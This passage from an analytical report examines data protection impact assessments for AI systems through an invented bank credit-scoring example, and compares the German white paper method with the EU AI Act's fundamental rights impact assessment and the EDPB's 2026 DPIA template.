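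In later, broader work on AI, Roßnagel and Friedewald (2022) argue in *Die Zukunft von Privatheit und Selbstbestimmung* that big data and AI make it easier to predict and influence the behaviour of individuals and groups, and let organisations leave the evaluation of people to algorithms. Organisations can see more about the people whose data they process, while those people find it harder to see how the processing works. Because the effects increasingly reach third parties and whole social groups, Roßnagel and Friedewald ask how far individuals can still exercise a right to control their own data, and suggest considering additional safeguards and collective responsibilities.

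Karaboga (2022), a colleague of Friedewald's at Fraunhofer ISI, proposes a "multi-stakeholder" DPIA in a volume that Friedewald co-edited. Together with other measures, it is meant to address harms that a focus on the individual misses, without giving up individual rights. Karaboga is taking up Friedewald's 2017 complaint about the GDPR's focus on individuals.

### A worked example: credit scoring

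The following example is invented and is not one of the twelve tests. A bank wants to score applicants for consumer loans with a learned model, a program that derives its rules from past data instead of having programmers write them. The data come from 200,000 earlier loans and include income, employment, postcode and account transactions. The model estimates each applicant's probability of default, and the bank automatically refuses anyone above 8%.

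The bank clearly meets the threshold for an impact assessment. It evaluates people systematically by automated means and uses the results to make decisions that significantly affect them, which is the first case in Article 35(3). Having an employee sign each refusal would not remove the duty if the decision still rested on the score.

In the preparation phase, the team identifies the data subjects, who include the applicants, the earlier borrowers whose data trained the model, and people who appear in the transactions, such as landlords and relatives. The team must also ask whether the bank needs all these data. If a model without the transactions predicts defaults almost as well, the bank should use that model.

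The team then goes through the protection goals, treating the bank itself as a potential attacker:

| Goal | Possible risk | Possible measure |
|---|---|---|
| Data minimisation | The bank analyses transactions that hardly improve the score | Remove inputs that add little |
| Availability | A system failure delays an urgent loan | Let staff decide without the score |
| Integrity | Wrong or outdated data lead to a refusal | Check the data and test each version of the model |
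| Confidentiality | The model's supplier can read applicants' transactions | Restrict and log access |
| Unlinkability | The marketing department uses low scores to sell expensive credit | Separate the scores from marketing data |
| Transparency | Applicants cannot find out why the bank refused them | Give the main reasons for each refusal |
| Intervenability | Applicants cannot effectively contest a refusal | Give trained staff the authority to overturn it |

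The protection need is high because applicants depend on the bank's decision, may suffer considerable consequences and can hardly check the score. It would not reach the level "very high" for most consumer loans, since the applicant's existence does not directly depend on the loan. The bank might have to reconsider this for people who need to refinance debts to keep their home.

So far, the method works well. It identifies risks that a bank concerned only with defaults and data theft would miss, such as the use of low scores in marketing. Three features of the model are harder for the method to handle.

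The first is opaque inference. The model may give a lower score to people who make frequent payments to pharmacies and clinics, which in effect penalises illness even though the bank never recorded a diagnosis. A data flow diagram shows the transactions entering the model and the score leaving it, but not this connection. The team can find it only by testing the model, for example by changing the pharmacy payments in otherwise identical applications and comparing the scores. The reasons given to applicants may also only approximate a calculation that combines hundreds of inputs.

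Retraining causes a different problem. If the bank retrains the model every month, an applicant with an estimated default probability of 7.6% in March would receive a loan, but the April version might estimate 8.3% for the same application and lead to a refusal. A checksum can show that nobody has tampered with the model, but not that the new version treats people fairly. Any retraining could change the risk and so call for a review, but a full DPIA every month is hardly practical. The bank could instead set limits in the original DPIA. For example, it might test every version on the same applications and reopen the assessment if the refusal rate for any monitored group rises by more than two percentage points, or if the developers add a new kind of data.

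Effects on groups are the hardest to deal with. Suppose that 10,000 applicants would repay their loans if they received them. The bank refuses 20% of the 1,000 who live in one poor district (200 people), but only 8% of the 9,000 who live elsewhere in the city (720 people). Each of the 200 receives a plausible explanation, and none can see the pattern. The bank cannot observe it directly either, because it only learns whether applicants repay if it lends to them. It would have to estimate the difference, or lend to a random sample of applicants just above the limit and see how many repay.

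The difference might remain even with all the measures in the table in place, because accurate, encrypted and well-documented data can still produce it. To find out whether the model disadvantages an ethnic group, the bank may also need data on ethnic origin, which data minimisation would otherwise rule out collecting. The team already has to consider discrimination when it rates the interference, so it could add a separate test of the model's effects on groups at that point instead of broadening one of the protection goals to cover them.

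Finally, the team judges the residual risk. Suppose that removing the postcode and the transactions lowers the refusal rate for creditworthy people in the district from 20% to 11%, compared with 8% in the rest of the city. The bank would still refuse about 30 more of them than it would at the 8% rate. Under the white paper's approach, the bank cannot use the small number of people affected as a reason to dismiss this. One assessor might still call the remaining risk limited because refused applicants can go to another bank, while another might call it serious because other banks may use similar models. The bank's own judgement of this risk determines whether it tells the supervisory authority about the system before putting it into use.

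### How organisations carry out DPIAs

In *Privacy Impact Assessments in the Wild*, Iwaya, Alaqra and colleagues (2024) reviewed research on how PIAs and DPIAs are used in practice. They searched four scientific databases in November 2023, found 746 publications and included 45, leaving out studies that tested a method only on hypothetical cases. The 28 qualitative studies they appraised had methodological deficiencies, only four studies were quantitative, and some results contradicted each other. Marit Hansen co-wrote both this review and the white paper. Iwaya and colleagues conclude that there is still too little evidence on how widely organisations use such assessments and how effective they are. The lack of proof that the Forum Privatheit method works is therefore typical of the field.

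Malte Hansen of the University of Oslo and colleagues provide more recent figures from an anonymous online survey in March 2025. The survey is not fully independent of Friedewald's work, since one of the researchers, Greta Runge, works at Fraunhofer ISI and another, Meiko Jensen, co-wrote the manual. It has 29 usable responses, so 17% means five people. Most respondents had several years' experience with DPIAs, and 62% worked in organisations with at least 1,000 employees. The researchers recruited them partly through professional networks, and people who answer such a survey probably take more interest in DPIAs than their peers, so ordinary practice may well be worse.

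Ninety per cent of respondents used text templates, and only two used DPIA software. Most organisations had data protection officers and IT experts in the team, but only 17% included representatives of data subjects, which matches Friedewald's expectation that broad participation would remain an exception. Respondents named the complexity of the processing (79%) and lack of time (59%) as the main challenges, while only 14% named unclear legal requirements. A quicker way to understand complicated systems would therefore help more than a better explanation of the law.

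This matters for a bank that buys its model from a supplier, because the supplier may be the only one able to explain how the model works. In the survey, 86% of respondents asked external processors for information when any were involved, but only 38% involved third parties in describing the processing. A list of risks from the supplier is a poor substitute for that involvement, because the supplier does not know how the bank will use the score.

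Reviews were also irregular. Of the respondents, 55% reviewed their DPIAs at least once a year, 59% after a change in the process and 52% after a change in the information system, while 7% never did. Hansen and colleagues suggest that, on a strict reading of the GDPR, the 41% who did not name process changes as a trigger would be breaking the law. That probably overstates the problem, because the duty depends on a change in the risk, and a regular review may catch such a change soon enough. An annual review would be too late for the bank in the example, which would put twelve versions of its model into use between reviews.

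Outsiders can rarely check the quality of DPIA results. Only 7% of respondents published their DPIAs, although 41% shared them with external stakeholders on request. Among respondents, 58% rated their organisation's results as good or very good, and only one rated them as poor.

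## The method beside the EU AI Act and the EU's 2026 template

Systems like the bank's now also fall under the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024. Article 27 requires some deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) before they use a high-risk AI system. Under the Act, a deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority. In the credit-scoring example, the bank is both the deployer and the controller.

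Friedewald does not appear to have published a view on Article 27 or the FRIA. In *Einleitung*, their 2022 introduction to a volume on AI, democracy and privacy, he and Roßnagel drew attention to the use of algorithms to steer economic and social behaviour, but this was a general remark about AI. The comparison below therefore draws on the legal texts and the white paper, and its conclusions should not be attributed to him.

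### What the AI Act requires

Public bodies, and private companies that provide public services, must carry out a FRIA for most of the high-risk uses in Annex III of the Act, which include education, employment and law enforcement. Critical infrastructure is exempt. These public services include healthcare, social services and housing, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 96*, a copy of the Act's explanatory text. Any deployer must also carry out a FRIA if it uses AI to assess people's creditworthiness, or to assess risks and set prices in life and health insurance. An ordinary company that screens job applicants with AI does not need a FRIA, although it may well need a DPIA.

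The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27*, on a European Commission website, lists what the assessment must contain:

1. a description of the processes in which the deployer will use the system;
2. the period and frequency of use;
3. the categories of people and groups that the system is likely to affect;
4. the specific risks of harm to them, taking into account information from the provider, the company that developed the system or sells it under its own name;
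5. a description of how human oversight will work;
6. the measures the deployer will take if the risks materialise, including internal governance and a complaints procedure.

The duty applies to the first use of a system. In similar cases, the deployer may rely on an earlier FRIA or on an assessment by the provider. The deployer must update the information if it considers any of the six elements out of date. It must also notify the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, of the results, using a questionnaire template that the Commission's AI Office has to develop.

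Article 26(9) of the AI Act requires deployers to use the provider's information when they carry out a DPIA (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 26*). Under Article 13, this information must cover the system's accuracy, known risks and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups. A bank that buys its model thus gets better material for its DPIA, but the provider does not have to take part in the assessment.

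Public authorities must also register their use of a high-risk system in an EU database, with summaries of the FRIA and any DPIA. For law enforcement, migration and border control, the entry goes into a non-public section and does not need the summaries. The public would therefore learn little about a system like the station cameras discussed at Ispra. Private deployers such as the bank do not have to register.

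### The timetable and the future of Article 35

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Technical standards and national authorities were not ready, so the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI omnibus, postponed the duties. It entered into force on 27 July 2026. Articles 26 and 27 now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, including credit scoring. For AI in products covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the high-risk rules apply from 2 August 2028, but Article 27 does not cover that category.

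If a high-risk system is on the market or in service before the relevant date, the Act's rules apply to it only once its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. A bank that introduces its scoring model in November 2027 might therefore not need a FRIA for years, though it would still need a DPIA from the start. It is debatable whether monthly retraining counts as a significant design change.

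The omnibus also changed how the FRIA relates to the DPIA. Under the original Article 27(4), the FRIA was to "complement" a DPIA that already met some of the FRIA's requirements. The new version lets the deployer refer to the relevant sections of the DPIA or copy them into the FRIA. This saves writing, but the deployer must still cover all six elements.

Article 35 of the GDPR has not changed, but a separate omnibus proposal would have the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the successor to the Article 29 Working Party, draw up a common template and methodology for DPIAs. The Commission would then adopt both by an implementing act, which could make them compulsory (Matheson, *EDPB adopts common DPIA template*). The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They still had to negotiate with the European Parliament,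 and on 23 November Duball described the changes as work in progress (*McGrath unpacks European Commission's stance on digital rulebook updates*, 2026).

The Council's position would keep the current definition of personal data, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). A narrower definition would take some processing out of the DPIA's scope.

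### The FRIA and the white paper's process

| Point | White paper's DPIA process | FRIA under Article 27 |
|---|---|---|
| Who assesses | The controller, through a team it appoints | The deployer |
| Whose risks count | Data subjects, including third parties whose data the system processes | People and groups that the system is likely to affect |
| Which rights | Mainly privacy and data protection, but also freedom of expression and protection against discrimination | All fundamental rights |
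| Consultation | Data subjects or their representatives, for example in focus groups | No duty |
| Publication | Recommended, in a shortened version if necessary | No general duty, but most public authorities register a summary |
| Independent review | A check in the review phase | No duty, but an authority receives the results |
| Repetition | Continuous monitoring, with all or part of the DPIA repeated | An update when the deployer considers the information out of date |

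The FRIA covers more rights and people, but it leads to a weaker decision. Unlike the white paper's process, Article 27 has no test of necessity and sets no level of risk at which the deployer must stop or consult an authority. The deployer has to describe what it will do if harm occurs, which does not itself prevent the harm. However, other parts of the Act require the provider to reduce risks during development.

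This division of work resembles the white paper's 2016 proposal for separate assessments by manufacturers and controllers, but that proposal relied on manufacturers' goodwill. The Act requires providers of high-risk AI to carry out risk management. This helps because organisations often assess a system too late to change it.

Article 27 also partly answers Friedewald's 2017 criticism that data protection law focuses on individuals, because the deployer must name the groups at risk. The wider range of rights meets another of his demands. His concern about self-assessment remains but is weaker. A controller contacts the data protection authority only if it judges its own residual risk to be high, whereas a deployer must normally report the results of every FRIA. However, the deployer does not have to wait for approval, and Article 27 sets no deadline for the authority that receives the results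 to respond.

Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, may provide a better check. Under the amended Article 77, they can go through the market surveillance authority to obtain documents they need for their work. An equality body that suspected a bank of discriminatory lending could ask for the bank's FRIA.

The Act does little about participation. Recital 96 suggests that deployers could involve representatives of affected groups, independent experts and civil society organisations, but the binding text does not mention this. Article 27 is therefore weaker on this point than Article 35(9) of the GDPR, which Friedewald expected to have little effect. The FRIA also leaves out effects on society that do not amount to a risk for particular people or groups, and the cumulative effects of several organisations' systems.

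Article 27 also does not explain how to identify or rate the risks. Many organisations that develop or use high-risk AI do not know how to do this systematically, according to *Hochrisiko-KI* (2025), a press release from the EU's fundamental rights agency (FRA) about its interviews with providers, deployers and experts. The white paper filled a similar gap for Article 35, and parts of it would be useful here, especially its questions about how far people depend on the organisation and whether they can defend themselves. The protection goals would help less because they concern how data is handled.

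### The bank's FRIA

The bank in the example must carry out a FRIA because it assesses creditworthiness, whether or not it provides a public service. Suppose it has removed the postcode and account transactions from the model, as the DPIA suggested, and introduces the system in January 2028.

| Element | The bank's entry | Already in the DPIA? |
|---|---|---|
| Process | The model scores each application, and the bank refuses anyone with an estimated default probability above 8% | Yes |
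| Period and frequency | Every application, with a new version of the model each month | Largely |
| People and groups | Applicants, and in particular residents of the poor district | Individuals yes, groups only if the team considered them |
| Risks of harm | The bank refuses 11% of creditworthy residents of the district, but 8% elsewhere | Only if the team tested effects on groups |
| Human oversight | Trained staff can overturn a refusal | Yes, under intervenability |
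| Response to harm | Withdraw the version, reconsider refused applications and answer complaints | In part |

About half of this repeats the DPIA, so the bank could cross-reference that part. The main addition is that the bank must state risks to groups, so examining the difference between districts no longer depends on the team's diligence. The bank must also plan what to do if those risks occur. For example, it could undertake to reconsider all refusals from the previous month if the gap between districts grew from three percentage points to five. Finally, it must send the results to the market surveillance authority, which for banks is usually the financial supervisor.

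The omnibus also eases one problem from the DPIA, which is that the bank may need data on ethnic origin to test for discrimination. A new Article 4a allows deployers to process such data to detect and correct bias where this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. The bank must restrict access to the data, delete them once it has corrected the bias, and not share them with other parties, so it could not simply send them to the model's supplier for testing. Article 4a does not oblige deployers to carry out these tests.

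Neither assessment settles whether a gap of three percentage points is acceptable or covers the combined effect of several banks. Suppose a creditworthy resident of the district applies to two banks, each of which wrongly refuses 11% of such people. If the banks' errors are independent, the chance that both refuse is 0.11 × 0.11, or about 1.2%. If both use the same supplier's model with the same data and limit, it is 11%. Each bank would report 11% in either case, so neither FRIA would show that the applicant is about nine times as likely to be refused by both when they share a model. A financial supervisor that received both FRIAs could notice the common supplier, but Article 27 does not require it to compare them.

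### The EDPB's template for DPIAs

While the AI Office works on a questionnaire for the FRIA, the data protection authorities have drafted a common template for the DPIA. The EDPB adopted it on 10 March 2026 and published it for consultation on 14 April. Most respondents in the March 2025 survey already used text templates, so a common template could affect practice more than another handbook would.

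The EDPB's *Template [2026] for Data Protection Impact Assessment (‘DPIA’) Explainer* (2026) describes seven sections, numbered from 0 to 6:

- Section 0 identifies the controller, the assessment team and the scope, including what the team has left out and why.
- Section 1 describes the data, purposes, data flows and technical components.
- Section 2 covers the legal basis, data minimisation and existing or planned safeguards.
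- Section 3 deals with necessity, proportionality and the risks of the processing when it works as planned.
- Section 4 covers risks from errors, misuse and attacks, then rates all the risks and sets out further measures.
- Section 5 records the advice of the data protection officer and the views of data subjects.
- Section 6 contains the decision to abandon the processing, consult the authority, proceed as planned or proceed on conditions.

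The division between sections 3 and 4 is close to the white paper's view of organisations as potential attackers. Section 3 covers risks that exist "even if everything works exactly as designed", such as those from unique identifiers or long retention periods. The bank's refusals of creditworthy applicants belong there, since they can happen without a software fault or data theft. A controller used to thinking only about security would have to leave section 3 empty or start looking for such risks.

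The two methods differ more in how they rate risk. The EDPB describes risk as likelihood multiplied by severity, usually on scales with two to five levels. The controller can adjust the result for factors such as a very large number of data subjects or their dependence on the organisation. It rates the risk first with the measures originally planned, then again after adding further measures, to find the residual risk. Friedewald and his co-authors reject such calculations and ask for a reasoned argument instead.

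Their objection applies only in part. The EDPB does not add the risks up, so a large number of minor risks cannot outweigh a serious one, and it accepts words such as "low" and "high" in place of figures. But multiplying severity by likelihood can still mislead. On a scale from 1 to 4, a leak of all the bank's customer data might have a severity of 4 and a likelihood of 1, while an annoying but harmless error in letters might have a severity of 1 and a likelihood of 4, so both would score 4. The EDPB partly corrects for this by noting that a very severe risk may be unacceptable even if it is unlikely.

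Controllers can keep using the German method. They may assess risks as they prefer and use the form to record the results, and the EDPB's list of national guidance links to the Standard Data Protection Model. However, they would have to explain their levels of likelihood and severity. The white paper lacks a scale for likelihood, so its users would need to add one.

The form makes only a small change on participation. A controller that considered it inappropriate or impossible to involve data subjects must explain why. Publication remains voluntary, but the controller must record whether it plans to publish the DPIA.

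Reed Smith's *One template to rule them all* welcomes the template because companies active in several countries have had to work out which format each authority would accept. PPC Land's *EDPB's first ever DPIA template finally lands but experts want more* quotes complaints that it came almost eight years after the GDPR began to apply. The consultation ended on 9 June 2026. The EDPB says that once the template is final, national authorities are to adopt it as their only form or make their own forms compatible with it. As of early December 2026, the EDPB does not appear to have published a final version.

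### One assessment or two?

An organisation that needs both a DPIA and a FRIA could combine them. Both require a description of the system, a list of the people affected and an account of human intervention. Separate teams might describe the same model differently or choose conflicting measures, for example if one team deletes data that the other needs to test for bias. A joint workshop would also save time because the lawyers and developers would meet only once. Friedewald and Wright's earlier surveillance impact assessment is a precedent, as it combined privacy and ethical assessment.

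There are also good reasons to keep the two assessments separate. The DPIA must establish whether the processing is necessary and whether a high risk remains, which Article 27 does not require. The results may go to different authorities, and the financial supervisor does not need every detail of the bank's data security. A combined assessment may also give too little attention to rights, such as protection against discrimination, that do not fit the protection goals. If a bank filled its FRIA with cross-references to its DPIA, both documents could easily have the same gap.

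The best arrangement is probably a joint investigation with separate conclusions. The bank would describe the system once, consult applicants and community organisations once, and keep a single list of measures. It would then decide under the GDPR whether it may process the data and whether it must consult the data protection authority. Separately, it would state in the FRIA which groups the model could harm and what it will do if that happens. The amended Article 27 allows this. A joint investigation would also make the bank test for effects on groups before it completes the DPIA, while it can still change the model or decide not to use it.
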